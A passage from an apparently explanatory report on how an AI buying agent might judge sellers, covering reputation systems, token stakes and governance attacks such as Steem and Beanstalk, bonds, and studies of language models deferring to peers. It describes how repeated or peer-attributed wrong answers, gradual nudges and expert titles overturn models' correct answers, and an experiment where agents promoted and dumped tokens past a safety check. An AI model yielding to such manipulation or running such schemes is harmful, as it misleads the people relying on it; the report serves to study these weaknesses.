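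| Ranking method | Next seller ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of fellow customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Amplified flow predicted purchases about as well as counting fellow customers did, but capturing first place cost 23 times as much under amplified flow. Ordinary flow did poorly because it gave several sellers the same score for 78% of buyers.

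First place under amplified flow cost 20% of what the buyers had spent, but this figure overstates the protection. A place in the top 25 cost only 1.3%, so a fraudster can much more easily reach an agent that picks from a shortlist. A fraudster could also target the most valuable buyers. The largest had spent $12,612, and taking first place for that buyer alone cost $291, or 2.3%.

Anduin cannot rate every seller for every buyer. A buyer with no purchases gets no ratings, and a new seller gets none until a fellow customer pays it. With 90 days of data, 9.3% of the 813 buyers next chose a seller that Anduin could not rate, and with 15 days the share was 29.5%. The 813 buyers were an unusual group, making up 0.6% of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day period, since most of the others did not return in the following month. The test left out sellers with fewer than two buyers, so it shows little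 about how well Anduin would help an agent assess new ones.

More importantly, the test measured whether Anduin could predict a purchase, not whether the buyer was satisfied. Farms that buy satellite images may also buy rainfall data because they need both. Their purchases show that the data are relevant to farms, but not that the data are accurate.

A payment is a weak endorsement because buyers usually pay before using the product. About half of the buyer–seller pairs in the data had only one payment. Some of those buyers may have needed nothing more and others may have found the product useless, but Anduin counts both as support. When Ramji and colleagues measured each link by the number of days on which the buyer paid, amplified flow ranked the next seller first 25.5% of the time, its best result. Repeat payments on different days are also more likely to reflect satisfaction, so the cooperative's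 agent should prefer them to a large single payment.

The guarantee against manipulation also assumes that no honest fellow customer has paid the fraudster. A seller that delivers good readings on small orders and cheats on large ones will have many honest customers. Their payments raise its score and earn it a profit.

### Whether trust passes along a chain

Every system described here assumes that if the cooperative trusts one agent and that agent trusts a seller, the cooperative has some reason to trust the seller. Kamvar and colleagues state this assumption openly, saying they expect peers that provide honest files to also be honest about other peers.

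This is plausible if good service and honest endorsements both come from a general habit of honesty, but a fraudster can provide one without the other. In one of the EigenTrust simulations, some malicious peers acted as "spies" that provided only good files and gave all their trust to partners that provided only bad ones. The group achieved around 5,000 bad downloads for about 500 good uploads, compared with about 2,500 for malicious peers that each mixed good and bad files. Checking the spies' files would not expose them, because the files were real.

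An honest agent can do its own job well and still recommend others poorly. The satellite-image service may deliver perfect images but be unable to tell a good rain gauge from a bad one. A trader with an excellent record, who would have a high seed score in TraceRank, may never have checked a rainfall reading. The cooperative therefore needs a separate record of how each agent's past recommendations turned out. In *AgentValve*, a new seller can get its first credit without being judged, by paying a fee to one of the agents that the system trusts from the start.

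Even good recommenders lose information as a message passes between them. Suppose an agent with a gauge endorses 90% of accurate sellers and 20% of inaccurate ones, which gives its endorsement a likelihood ratio of 4.5. A second agent has no gauge. It endorses a seller 90% of the time if the first agent did, and 20% of the time if the first did not. It therefore endorses

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83% of accurate sellers

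0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 34% of inaccurate sellers

If the cooperative sees only the second agent's endorsement, the ratio is 83/34, or 2.4. Adding a third agent that relies on the second in the same way lowers the ratio to 1.8. If any agent in the chain is equally likely to endorse a seller whatever it hears, the ratio is 1 for that agent and every later one.

EigenTrust accounts for some loss of trust along a chain, because only a fraction 1 − *a* of it moves on in each round. Maximum flow has no such reduction, so a chain of ten links with a capacity of 10 each carries as much trust as a single link of 10. Anduin partly avoids this problem by using only routes with three links.

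Groups can also vouch for themselves in good faith. Suppose 30 farms in the next valley trade with one another, buy from the same rainfall seller and sincerely recommend it. None of them owns a gauge, and they all chose the seller because their planning software listed it first. If the cooperative trades with most of these farms, trust can reach the seller through many strong links, and because the farms are real, there is no narrow link to limit its score. Yet the 30 recommendations contain no evidence about whether the readings are accurate.

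Network defences can also mistake honest agents for fake ones. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes that several of these defences assume that honest participants are well connected to one another and have few links to fake ones. A group of honest newcomers with a single link to the rest of the market would look much like a fraudster's accounts. The paper also cites work by Schoenebeck and colleagues showing that attackers at the edge of a network can defeat some of these defences.

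Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, proposes a protocol that limits the damage each user can do, whether through malice or bad judgment, while letting groups with different tastes coexist. This limit depends on users finding out how their dealings went. Each of the 30 farms would need to compare the seller's readings with a rain gauge or another measure of rainfall.

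## Token holdings and stakes

Endorsements are easy to give, so a buyer may prefer to look at a seller's money instead. The rainfall seller displays $200,000 in tokens and a $500 bond. Blockchain users call both "stake", a word they also use for the votes that tokens carry and for the market value of a token that an agent issues in its own name.

| What people call stake | Example | What it can tell the cooperative | What the seller loses if a buyer proves the readings false |
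|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth in tokens | The $200,000 balance | The seller has money, or has borrowed it | Nothing directly |
| Voting power | The same tokens carry 2% of the votes in a data marketplace | How far the seller can influence the marketplace's rules | Nothing directly |
| Price of the seller's own token | Traders value all its tokens at $3 million | What traders hope to resell the token for | Any fall in the value of the tokens it still owns |
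| Bond | The $500 deposit | The seller accepts a loss if someone proves misconduct | Up to $500 |

Only the bond makes the seller pay for the particular thing that worries the cooperative.

### Why holdings might be evidence

People who own part of a network lose money if it fails, so they have a reason to look after it. Tally's *Price exposure and voting power* contrasts this with ordinary companies, which rely partly on the law and reputation to keep decision-makers in line. Most token systems instead link voting power to the token's price. Token holders also forgo interest they could earn elsewhere and risk the tokens losing value.

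Token-weighted votes are also attractive because fake identities don't add to them. A holder that spreads its tokens over 1,000 wallets has as many votes as before. Kiayias, Livshits and colleagues (2018) say in *A Puff of Steem* that weighting votes by coins can make Sybil attacks impossible.

The argument from ownership works best for misconduct that would damage the whole network. Suppose all the marketplace's tokens are worth $10 million and the seller owns 2% of them. If the seller destroyed the marketplace, it would lose $200,000. But if news of its false rainfall readings lowered the token's price by 0.1%, all holders together would lose $10,000, and the seller would lose only $200 of that. The balance is therefore some evidence that the seller won't sabotage the marketplace, but very little evidence that it won't cheat one farm.

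### A cost that falls harder on the dishonest

An expensive signal can still be uninformative. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a degree could help employers identify able workers even if the workers learned nothing useful from it. This works if studying is harder for less able people, so that only able people find the degree worth the effort.

Suppose buyers' confidence is worth *V* to a seller, whether honest or not. A signal separates the two kinds of seller only if

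cost to an honest seller < *V* < cost to a dishonest seller

A token balance usually fails this condition. If any seller with enough collateral can borrow tokens at 3.3% a year, displaying $200,000 for a week costs about $127. Honest and dishonest sellers will both pay that if buyers' confidence is worth $500, and neither will if it is worth $50. The dishonest seller may pay less in total, since it can return the tokens after its last theft, while an honest one has to keep displaying them.

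Voting power can be just as cheap. Placeholder's *How Much Does a Crypto-Vote Cost?* estimated the cost of matching the number of tokens used in a typical vote at 0x, a trading project governed by its token holders. Holders voted about 6.5 million tokens, worth $1.3 million, on each decision. Borrowing that many for a day cost about $120 in interest.

A voter who buys tokens can later sell them. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members use tokens to vote on rules and spending. In November 2023, an attacker bought tokens in one DAO, Indexed Finance, and proposed to take control of its funds. The attacker voted for the proposal and sold the tokens within ten hours of buying them, before voting ended. Other members narrowly defeated the proposal.

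An owner can also keep the votes and get rid of the risk. *Votes as buy orders*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes an attacker who buys tokens and at the same time bets that their price will fall. If the price falls by a dollar, the attacker loses a dollar on each token and gains a dollar on each bet. Locking the tokens would prevent a quick sale, but it wouldn't prevent this hedge.

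### Steemit's weighted upvotes

Steemit, a Reddit-like site for people, opened in 2016 and gave more weight to upvotes from users who had locked up more of its currency, STEEM. The posts with the most weighted votes shared a daily pool of new currency, with about 75% going to authors and the rest to voters. Users who withdrew their locked STEEM received it in 13 weekly instalments.

Unequal token holdings can put the wrong post first even if every voter is honest. Suppose two voters rate two posts from 0 to 1, and one voter has twice as many tokens as the other.

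| | Voter with 4 tokens | Voter with 2 tokens | Total of the ratings | Token-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Post B | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 3 |

Post B has more approval in total, but Post A wins. Kiayias and colleagues prove that whenever holdings are unequal, some set of opinions leads Steemit's formula to rank the wrong post first. The proof shows that such errors are possible but not how often they occur. It also treats every voter's opinion as equally valuable. A defender of token voting could reply that large holders may be better judges, but would need evidence for that.

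When users have equal holdings and vote honestly, the formula correctly ranks lists of up to 70 posts. Each full-strength vote uses about 2% of a user's voting power, which takes about 2.4 hours to recover, so a user can cast only 70 such votes in seven days. In longer lists, some votes count for less, and the formula may again rank the wrong post first.

Kiayias and colleagues also simulated adding between 1 and 100 selfish voters, who promoted a post that nobody liked, to a group of 100 honest voters. Past a certain point, adding a few more selfish voters severely damaged the ranking. Every voter had the same number of tokens, so the simulation does not show how much harm one rich manipulator could do.

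On the real site, many users paid for votes. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (Li and Palanisamy, 2019) examined 539 million operations by 1.12 million users up to August 2018. In 16% of money transfers, the sender attached only a link to a post, and the recipient then upvoted that post within its seven-day voting period. One recipient did this 113,068 times and earned nearly $1 million. A payment followed by a vote does not prove a sale, but many suspected sellers had account names containing words like "boost" and "upvote".

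The votes carried substantial weight because large holders rented their voting power to these accounts. The holders kept their tokens and their exposure to the price, yet they profited from votes that had nothing to do with a post's quality.

The timing of votes supports this. Voting weight peaked six seconds after a post appeared, too soon for a person to have read much of it. It peaked again at 1,803 seconds, just after the 30 minutes in which the site reduced voters' rewards. Many users evidently timed their votes to suit the reward formula.

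### The contest for Steem

Holders of STEEM also elected the operators of the Steem blockchain, on which the site ran. The top 20 candidates produced most of the new blocks, and any 17 of them could change the blockchain's rules. Each holder could vote for up to 30 candidates, with all of its tokens counting toward each one, so a large enough holder could choose all 20.

Li and Palanisamy found that votes were heavily concentrated in 2018. The most powerful voter controlled $19.8 million worth of votes, all from another user who had named that voter as a proxy. The second most powerful was an exchange, with $12.1 million. Of the top 20 block producers, 19 had the support of at least two of the three largest voters.

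In early 2020, Justin Sun, founder of the rival blockchain TRON, bought the company behind Steemit. The company owned about 20% of all STEEM and had promised not to vote with it. The elected producers did not know what Sun would do with these tokens, so they changed the software to stop the company's accounts from voting. On 2 March, newcomers replaced all 20 producers within an hour and removed the restriction.

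*Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) traced how this happened. Eight voters who had been absent for years, or had never voted, suddenly chose the same candidates through the same proxy. They included three of the restricted accounts and the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex. The smallest number of voters needed to account for more than half of block production fell from 49 to 2. The paper concludes that the takeover involved "well-known voters using well-known stakes", so a test for fake identities or forged balances would have found nothing wrong.

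Exchanges hold tokens mainly for their customers. The Block's *Tron takeover?* quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, as saying that the exchanges had voted with depositors' funds. If the price of STEEM had collapsed, much of the loss would have fallen on depositors who had not chosen how to vote. A large balance in an exchange's wallet was therefore poor evidence of how much the exchange itself had to lose.

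Users had considered the exchanges neutral, but the exchanges had earned this reputation when nobody had asked them to take sides. Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes immediately after the takeover. The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* reports that Sun defended the move and that TRON and Steemit planned to keep control for four to six weeks. Sun had some grounds for complaint, since the producers had frozen tokens that came with a company he had bought. On 20 March, the original producers started Hive, a copy of the blockchain without the company's tokens.

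### Beanstalk and the concentration of votes

Beanstalk, which issued a cryptocurrency meant to hold a steady value, lost about $182 million to a token vote on 17 April 2022. The attacker used a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single blockchain transaction. These loans need no collateral, because the whole transaction fails if the borrower does not repay.

According to Feichtinger and colleagues, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion, obtained two-thirds of Beanstalk's votes and used an emergency rule to carry out a proposal at once. The attacker had presented the proposal as a donation to Ukraine, but it transferred Beanstalk's assets to the attacker, who profited by about $76 million. The votes were genuine, so anyone who took holdings as a sign of commitment would, for a moment, have ranked the attacker as Beanstalk's most committed member.

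Many projects now defend against flash loans by requiring a delay between a proposal and the vote. The delay does not stop someone from borrowing tokens for longer or buying them. In 14 of the 28 real incidents in the survey, an attacker used control of tokens.

Low turnout makes such attacks easier. Feichtinger and colleagues studied 26 DAOs and found that, on average, only 5% of all tokens were used in recent votes. Voting power was also concentrated in many of them. In Compound, a lending project, 12 delegates could form a majority of the delegated votes, and in Braintrust, a hiring network, one delegate held a majority. A delegate votes with tokens that belong to others, so its voting power is an even weaker measure of what it stands to lose than an ordinary balance is.

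### Buterin's criticism and the replies

Buterin has criticised token voting for years. In 2021, ForkLog reports, he identified two main problems: token holders are unequal and have different incentives from other users, and attackers can buy votes. In FXStreet's *Vitalik thinks token-based decentralized governance is holding DeFi back* (2021), he also points out that when tokens are lent, the borrower "has governance power without economic interest", while the lender has the reverse. He suggested looking at systems that give each person one vote.

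Small holders may sell their votes cheaply. Suppose a holder has $1,000 in tokens and a hostile proposal would halve their value. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that this holder's vote decides the outcome, selling it costs the holder 5 cents on average. A bribe of 10 cents is therefore profitable, even though the holder would lose $500 if the proposal passed. DefiLlama's *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* reports that several services now operate markets for voting rights.

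Defenders of token voting reply that other systems have similar or worse faults. *A Review of DAO Governance* (2025) notes that blockchain voting can fix problems in shareholder votes, such as uncounted ballots and confusion over who may vote with lent shares, though it does not remove the conflict between large and small holders. According to Li and Palanisamy, supporters of Steem's system argue that a few groups of miners control blockchains like Bitcoin. The investment firm Greenfield Capital defends vote lending and says the real task is to design incentives that keep influence tied to economic interest.

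A limited supply of tokens for sale also makes some attacks difficult. Feichtinger and colleagues compared the tokens for sale on two versions of Uniswap, a large decentralised exchange, with the votes an attacker would need. An attacker could not have bought enough there to exceed all the delegated votes in any of the DAOs they measured, but in two DAOs the attacker could have exceeded the average number of votes cast. These figures leave out tokens that could be bought on other exchanges or borrowed, so they understate the danger.

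The replies support token voting as a workable way to make decisions, at least in some organisations, but they give the cooperative no reason to think that large holders sell better rainfall data. According to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026), Buterin called for new kinds of DAO in January 2026 because the current design was inefficient and open to capture.

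### The price of an agent's own token

An agent or its owner can also issue a token and let people trade it. If traders research agents carefully and profit when they are right, the price could combine many independent judgments. This works only if the token's value depends on the agent's work and traders know something about that work.

In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) studied crypto projects that present themselves as AI investors. Two of the three researchers work at Pantera Capital, which invests in cryptocurrency. In their sample, the agents' tokens fell an average of 93% from their peak prices. SOL, the currency of the blockchain most of the agents ran on, fell 54% from peak to trough.

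Token values had little relation to the money the agents managed. For example, the tokens of an agent called Axelrod were worth $22.7 million at their peak, but the agent never managed more than $2,244. Of ten agents with published peak dates, seven reached their highest token value in the same 20 days, between 26 December 2024 and 14 January 2025. A wave of enthusiasm for AI tokens could explain this timing, whereas changes in each agent's own performance are unlikely to.

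An agent could also do well while its token holders did badly. Across 11 projects, the agents' own funds were up $34.3 million at the last count, while 925,323 token holders had lost a combined $191.7 million. Truth Terminal's own fund lost money while its holders gained. A token's price therefore did not reliably follow the agent's results, even for agents whose stated job was to make money, and it would be even weaker evidence about a seller of rainfall data.

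Buyers cannot always tell what an agent did. Yu and colleagues reviewed ten leading projects and found that only three actively traded with pooled money. Public records showed the trades of some agents, but not whether software or a person had made them.

Many agent tokens rarely trade. *Web3 x AI Agents (2025)* examined 979 tokens and found that 39% had a total market value below $100,000. It describes the typical token as dormant. The price of such a token may reflect one old trade, and a promoter with a few thousand dollars might be able to move it.

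An agent can also launch a token, promote it and then sell. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) reproduced this pattern in an experimental market of AI agents. A safety check intervened most often against suspected schemes of this kind, but it allowed most of the events it categorised and did not cover the agents' messages. The experiment shows one way an agent's statements about a token can raise its price, much as with the tokens that agents promoted on Moltbook. However, it assigned roles to the agents and set up the pattern in advance, so it does not show that agents would start such schemes by themselves.

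Some projects try to link tokens to performance. *Toward Web 4.0* describes Recall, where users stake tokens on agents they expect to do well, and the agents compete in tests with measurable results. The test results would be useful to a buyer, but the amount staked on an agent adds information only if its backers know something that isn't already clear from the results.

### When a bond deters

If a seller cares only about money and has no future business to protect, a bond deters cheating when

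chance of detection × bond > gain from cheating

Suppose a seller posts a $1,000 bond and has a 20% chance of losing it if it cheats. The expected loss from cheating is $200, so the seller would lose money on average by taking a single client's $100 advance payment and not delivering.

Now suppose the seller shows the same bond to 50 clients, each of whom risks $100. Cheating all of them brings in $5,000. If the chance of detection is still 20%, the expected loss is still $200, or 1/25 of the gain.

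Having more clients may also make detection more likely. If each client independently has a 20% chance of catching the seller, the chance that at least one of 50 does is 1 − 0.8⁵⁰, or more than 99.99%. But the seller would still lose only $1,000 and keep $4,000. Under this assumption, the bond deters cheating with up to eight clients. With nine, the $900 gain exceeds the expected loss of $866.

If all 50 clients claimed their $100 from the $1,000 bond, each would get $20, even though each might believe that the bond covers its claim ten times over. The cooperative's agent therefore needs to know the total that a seller could take from everyone relying on the same bond. To deter the seller from cheating all 50 clients, the bond would have to exceed $5,000 if detection were certain, and $25,000 if the chance of detection were 20%. A marketplace could help by reserving part of the bond for each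 open order, as *AgentValve* does with credit.

A bond can also meet Spence's condition. Suppose locking up $1,000 costs $33 a year in interest, and an honest seller has a 2% chance of losing the bond through a mistaken ruling. The honest seller's expected cost is $33 + $20 = $53. A seller that plans to cheat and has a 20% chance of losing the bond faces an expected cost of $33 + $200 = $233. If posting the bond is worth $100 to either seller, only the honest one will post it. But if the dishonest seller can cheat 50 clients, the bond is worth far more than $233 to it, and it will post the bond too.

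The bond helps separate honest sellers from cheats because cheats have a 20% chance of losing it and honest sellers have a 2% chance. If both lost their bonds equally often, posting one would not be evidence of honesty. Borrowed money undermines a bond less easily than it undermines a displayed balance, because a borrower who forfeits the bond still owes the lender.

A bond's value also depends on the asset in which it is posted. If the seller posts its $1,000 bond in its own token and the price falls by 93%, the bond is worth $70 and the expected loss drops from $200 to $14. News of the seller's fraud could cause the fall, so the bond may lose its value just when clients need it. Posting the bond in a dollar-backed token avoids this problem.

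The seller also must not be able to withdraw the bond before anyone can detect the fraud. A farmer who takes three weeks to notice false rainfall readings gets no protection from a bond that the seller can withdraw after one week.

A bond protects only against misconduct that someone can prove, and the cooperative may never find out if the seller passes its harvest plans to a grain trader. If the trader pays $5,000 and the chance of proving the leak is 5%, the bond would have to exceed $100,000 to deter the leak. The seller's $500 bond is enough to secure a few small data orders, but it gives the cooperative's secrets almost no protection.

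### What a token vote can settle

Some marketplaces might use a token vote to decide whether a seller forfeits its bond. Members who agreed to this procedure when they joined can have good reason to accept the ruling, since disputes have to be settled somehow. But in a dispute over how much rain fell, for example, the ruling can settle who gets the money without being good evidence of the actual rainfall.

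Some token votes make their own result true. If members agree to set the marketplace's fee by token vote and the vote favours 2%, the fee is 2%. A member may think this is too high, but it cannot say that the vote got the fee wrong. A vote on whether 12 mm of rain fell on Tuesday can be wrong, because the rainfall does not depend on the voters.

For a vote to be good evidence about the rain, each voter's weight should depend on their accuracy. A voter who is right with probability *p* multiplies the odds of the answer they choose by *p*/(1 − *p*), so the correct weight for independent votes is the logarithm of that ratio. A voter who is right 90% of the time should have about 5.4 times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time. Token holdings would match these weights only by coincidence.

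Suppose five independent voters are each right 60% of the time. If they have equal votes, the majority is right 68% of the time. If votes are weighted by tokens and one voter owns 51% of them, that voter alone decides the result, which is then right 60% of the time.

The seller may even be able to vote on decisions about itself. It owns 2% of the marketplace's tokens. If holders vote with only 5% of all tokens, as in the average DAO that Feichtinger and colleagues studied, the seller casts 40% of the votes.

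The agreement to accept a vote also has limits. The company behind Steemit had promised not to vote with its tokens. The producers wrote that promise into code without the company's consent, and the exchanges used their customers' tokens to reverse the change. Each side could claim to be defending the rules. The final count showed who controlled the blockchain, but not whether Steem's members had ever agreed to count those tokens.

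## How language models defer to peers

The cooperative's agent runs on a language model, which can give a signal much more or much less weight than the evidence behind it deserves. Suppose the agent has compared the rainfall seller's readings with the nearest gauge and concluded that they run too high. It then learns that six other agents call the readings accurate. A model defers when it changes an answer or choice because of what others say or who they are. Researchers have measured how often models defer in situations like this and which details about the other agents affect the rate.

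### Answering twice

The standard experiment adapts Solomon Asch's studies from the 1950s, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing a group agree on an obviously wrong answer. They often went along with the group. In the version for language models, researchers ask a question, record the model's answer, show it several peers' answers, and ask again. The researchers usually write the peers' answers themselves. A revision is harmful if the model abandons a right answer, and beneficial if it replaces a wrong answer with the right one. Researchers need to test both cases, because a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score on a test with only wrong peers.

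The first benchmarks appeared in 2024 and early 2025. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models followed unanimous peers more often as the number of peers grew, but that peers who disagreed with one another had little effect regardless of their number. Weng, Chen and Wang's benchmark, BenchForm (2025), showed that longer interaction and larger majorities may increase conformity, according to *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026).

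*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports a much larger test on 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The test used general-knowledge questions (MMLU), hard science questions (GPQA) and short factual questions with no answer options (SimpleQA). The table shows how often a model switched from a right answer to the peers' wrong one.

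| What the peers said | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong peers who claim to be certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong peers who give a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Models deferred to peers most often on questions they could not check for themselves. Across the 57 MMLU subjects, models conformed more where they were less accurate (a correlation of −0.92), but a model's size did not predict its conformity. On SimpleQA, peers led models to abandon 77.5% of correct answers that were numbers and 59.8% of those that named a person, which is a concern for an agent that works with rainfall figures.

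Some of this deference is reasonable. The models answered only 9.4% of SimpleQA questions correctly on their own, so they had little reason to prefer their own answer to one that four peers shared. Some of the right answers they gave up were lucky guesses, so Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at right answers that a model had kept when a single peer contradicted it. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

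*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested also conformed to peers, mainly when their answer was close to the model's own. The effect was negligible when the answers were far apart. Ten peers often had no more influence than five. The study suggests that a manipulator could lead a model away from its answer in small, plausible steps. For example, peers might persuade the cooperative's agent to change its rainfall figure from 12 mm to 13, then to 14, although it would have rejected a jump straight to 20.

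### Conformity without a speaker

A prompt that attributes the same answer to six peers also repeats that answer six times, so a model may be responding to the peers or to the repetition. Hu and Qu (2026) separated the two in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* by removing the peers and keeping the repeated answer. They tested six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on seven sets of questions.

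| Text added before the second answer | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six lines asserting an option that does not exist | 15.2% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six numbered people giving the same wrong answer | 57.4% |
| The same wrong answer six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Six named peers giving it in conversational language | 66.8% |
| A panel of six experts giving it | 79.4% |

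A request to double-check raised the error rate to 10.3% even without peers. From that level, the repeated answer alone added 56.2 points, which is 81% of the 69.1 points added by the expert panel. Attributing the answer to numbered people had less influence than attributing it to no one.

Deference to the user cannot easily explain the result, although a model may read an unattributed line as the user's own opinion. When Hu and Qu placed the wrong answer inside an unknown web page, it overturned 74.8% of right answers. When they placed it inside a corrupted log file, it overturned 67.7%.

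In a further test, two of the models abandoned 91.6% of their right answers after seeing a single unattributed line, and 51.3% after seeing a line from a single named speaker. With six lines, they abandoned 74.7% when one sentence was repeated and 62.7% when the lines came from six different speakers. A directory that prints one reviewer's verdict in six places might therefore influence the cooperative's agent at least as much as six reviewers would, although the extra copies add no evidence.

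After a harmful revision, the models gave the wrong answer an average probability of 0.92, so a buyer could not detect the problem by asking how sure the agent was.

### Whether wrong peers have more influence than right ones

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) concludes that wrong peers mislead models much more than right peers correct them. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions and then saw the answers of six peers. When the peers were split, the models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. Unanimous wrong peers raised the share of right answers abandoned by 47.3 points, to 62.9%, while unanimous right peers raised the share of wrong answers corrected by 18.8 points, to 51.5%. Qu and colleagues note that the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder, which may limit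 how much peers can help.

The choice of baseline also exaggerates the difference. In the split condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer already led each wrong one by three votes to one. Peers who all gave the right answer only extended this lead, while peers who all gave the same wrong answer reversed it.

Hu and Qu used the same questions but chose a more neutral baseline, a request to double-check the answer. When six unattributed lines gave a wrong answer, the share of right answers abandoned rose by 56.2 percentage points. When the six lines gave the right answer, the share of wrong answers corrected rose by 55.5 points, from 7.6% to 63.1%. In Hussain and Nielbo's test, peers who were right changed the model's answer more often than peers who were wrong.

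| Test | Right answers overturned by wrong peers | Wrong answers corrected by right peers |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, six peers | 62.9% | 51.5% |
| Hu and Qu, no speaker | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| Hu and Qu, expert panel | 79.4% | 78.4% |
| Hussain and Nielbo, MMLU | 22.8% | 59.6% |
| Hussain and Nielbo, GPQA | 54.8% | 70.0% |
| Hussain and Nielbo, SimpleQA | 71.0% | 94.3% |

Models are therefore not generally easier to mislead than to correct. But the nearly equal rates in Hu and Qu's test are still worrying, because a model usually has better grounds for its right answers than for its wrong ones. If it used those grounds, it would give up wrong answers much more readily than right ones. The small models hardly showed that difference. The larger models that Hussain and Nielbo tested showed it on general knowledge, but much less on the other two sets of questions.

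### Evidence and social pressure

In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two kinds of conformity. In informational conformity, people treat others' answers as evidence about the facts, while in normative conformity they go along to win acceptance or avoid conflict. Only informational conformity can be expected to improve the cooperative's purchases.

Bito and colleagues tested for normative conformity using a choice with no right answer. They told a model that it was in a meeting of 20 participants voting on whether to display a banana or an apple. They gave the model a private preference and told it that the peers it had asked preferred the other fruit. They then changed one sentence of the prompt at a time and ran each version 120 times on six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5.

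Four of the six models went along with their peers more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret, and five did so more often when the prompt said that the vote would count in their performance review. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to the public ballot but reacted strongly to the review. Five models also conformed more when told that their peers had inspected the room's lighting and wall colour, so most models responded both to social pressure and to signs that their peers were better informed.

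Praise from other agents also made a speaker more influential. The researchers showed the models a transcript of earlier meetings where several participants agreed with one speaker about meeting times and paint colours. Four models then followed that speaker's choice of fruit more often than a stranger's. In three models, some of this influence spread to another speaker in a shirt of the same colour, and one showed the opposite effect.

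The study covers a single trivial decision, and the models faced no real performance review. They may just have predicted how an employee would vote. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) proposes repeating such tests in groups where other agents can reward or punish disagreement. It also notes that instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, reduced conformity sharply in two model families and slightly in two others. This suggests that models learn to conform earlier, from the human text they first train on.

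### Experts and professors

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) compared advice from experts, friends and other language models. They gave Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 300 yes-or-no questions on each of reading comprehension, reasoning and ethics. Advice from each source was right half the time.

| Share of wrong advice that models followed | Reading | Reasoning | Ethics |
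|---|---|---|---|
| From nine experts | 36.5% | 39.0% | 63.9% |
| From nine other language models | 16.0% | 15.5% | 38.7% |

Friends had about as much influence as other models. These figures include mistakes the models would have made without advice. On their own, the models got about 11% of the reading questions wrong, so advice from nine other models added only about 5 percentage points to the error rate, and advice from nine experts added about 25.

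In a second experiment, one human and one language model gave opposite answers. The tested models changed their own answer in only 4% to 13% of cases. When they did, they moved towards the human's answer 81% to 95% of the time if the human was an expert, but only 28% to 40% of the time if the human was a friend.

Favouring experts did not help in this experiment because the researchers had made every source equally unreliable. It is often sensible elsewhere, since real experts are usually right more often than friends. In a market for agents, however, "expert" may be only a word in a seller's profile. If honest and dishonest sellers are equally likely to use it, its likelihood ratio is 1, so the word is no evidence of honesty.

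Job titles had a smaller effect in the study by Qu and colleagues. When the six peers were split, giving one of them a title such as "team leader" raised harmful revisions from 15.6% to 20.6% and slightly reduced beneficial ones. When the researchers increased the number of titled peers from one to five, the models followed the titled side about 30 percentage points more often. But each new title also moved a peer to that side, eventually giving it a five-to-one majority, so the effect of the titles cannot be separated from that of the majority.

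### Status against track record

A seller's past accuracy should matter more to the cooperative than its title. Batra and colleagues, whose debate experiments showed agents losing their independence, also tested whether models give more weight to a peer's accuracy than to its title. They showed each of their three small open models an argument from a peer that disagreed with it. The prompt described the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions.

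They measured the effect as a shift in the log-odds of the peer's answer against the model's own. The table converts the average shifts into odds multipliers, which can be compared with likelihood ratios.

| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a poor to a strong track record | × 1.8 | × 2.4 | × 6.7 |
| From an ordinary person to a professor | × 1.1 | × 1.0 | × 2.2 |
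| From no description to a professor with a poor record | × 0.8 | × 0.4 | × 0.4 |

Track record mattered more than status in all three models, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description at all. Track record should matter more, though the models may still have given it too little weight. Suppose a peer with a strong record chooses correctly between two answers nine times in ten, and one with a poor record does no better than chance. Changing the record from poor to strong should then multiply the odds on the peer's answer by 9, which is more than it did in any of the models.

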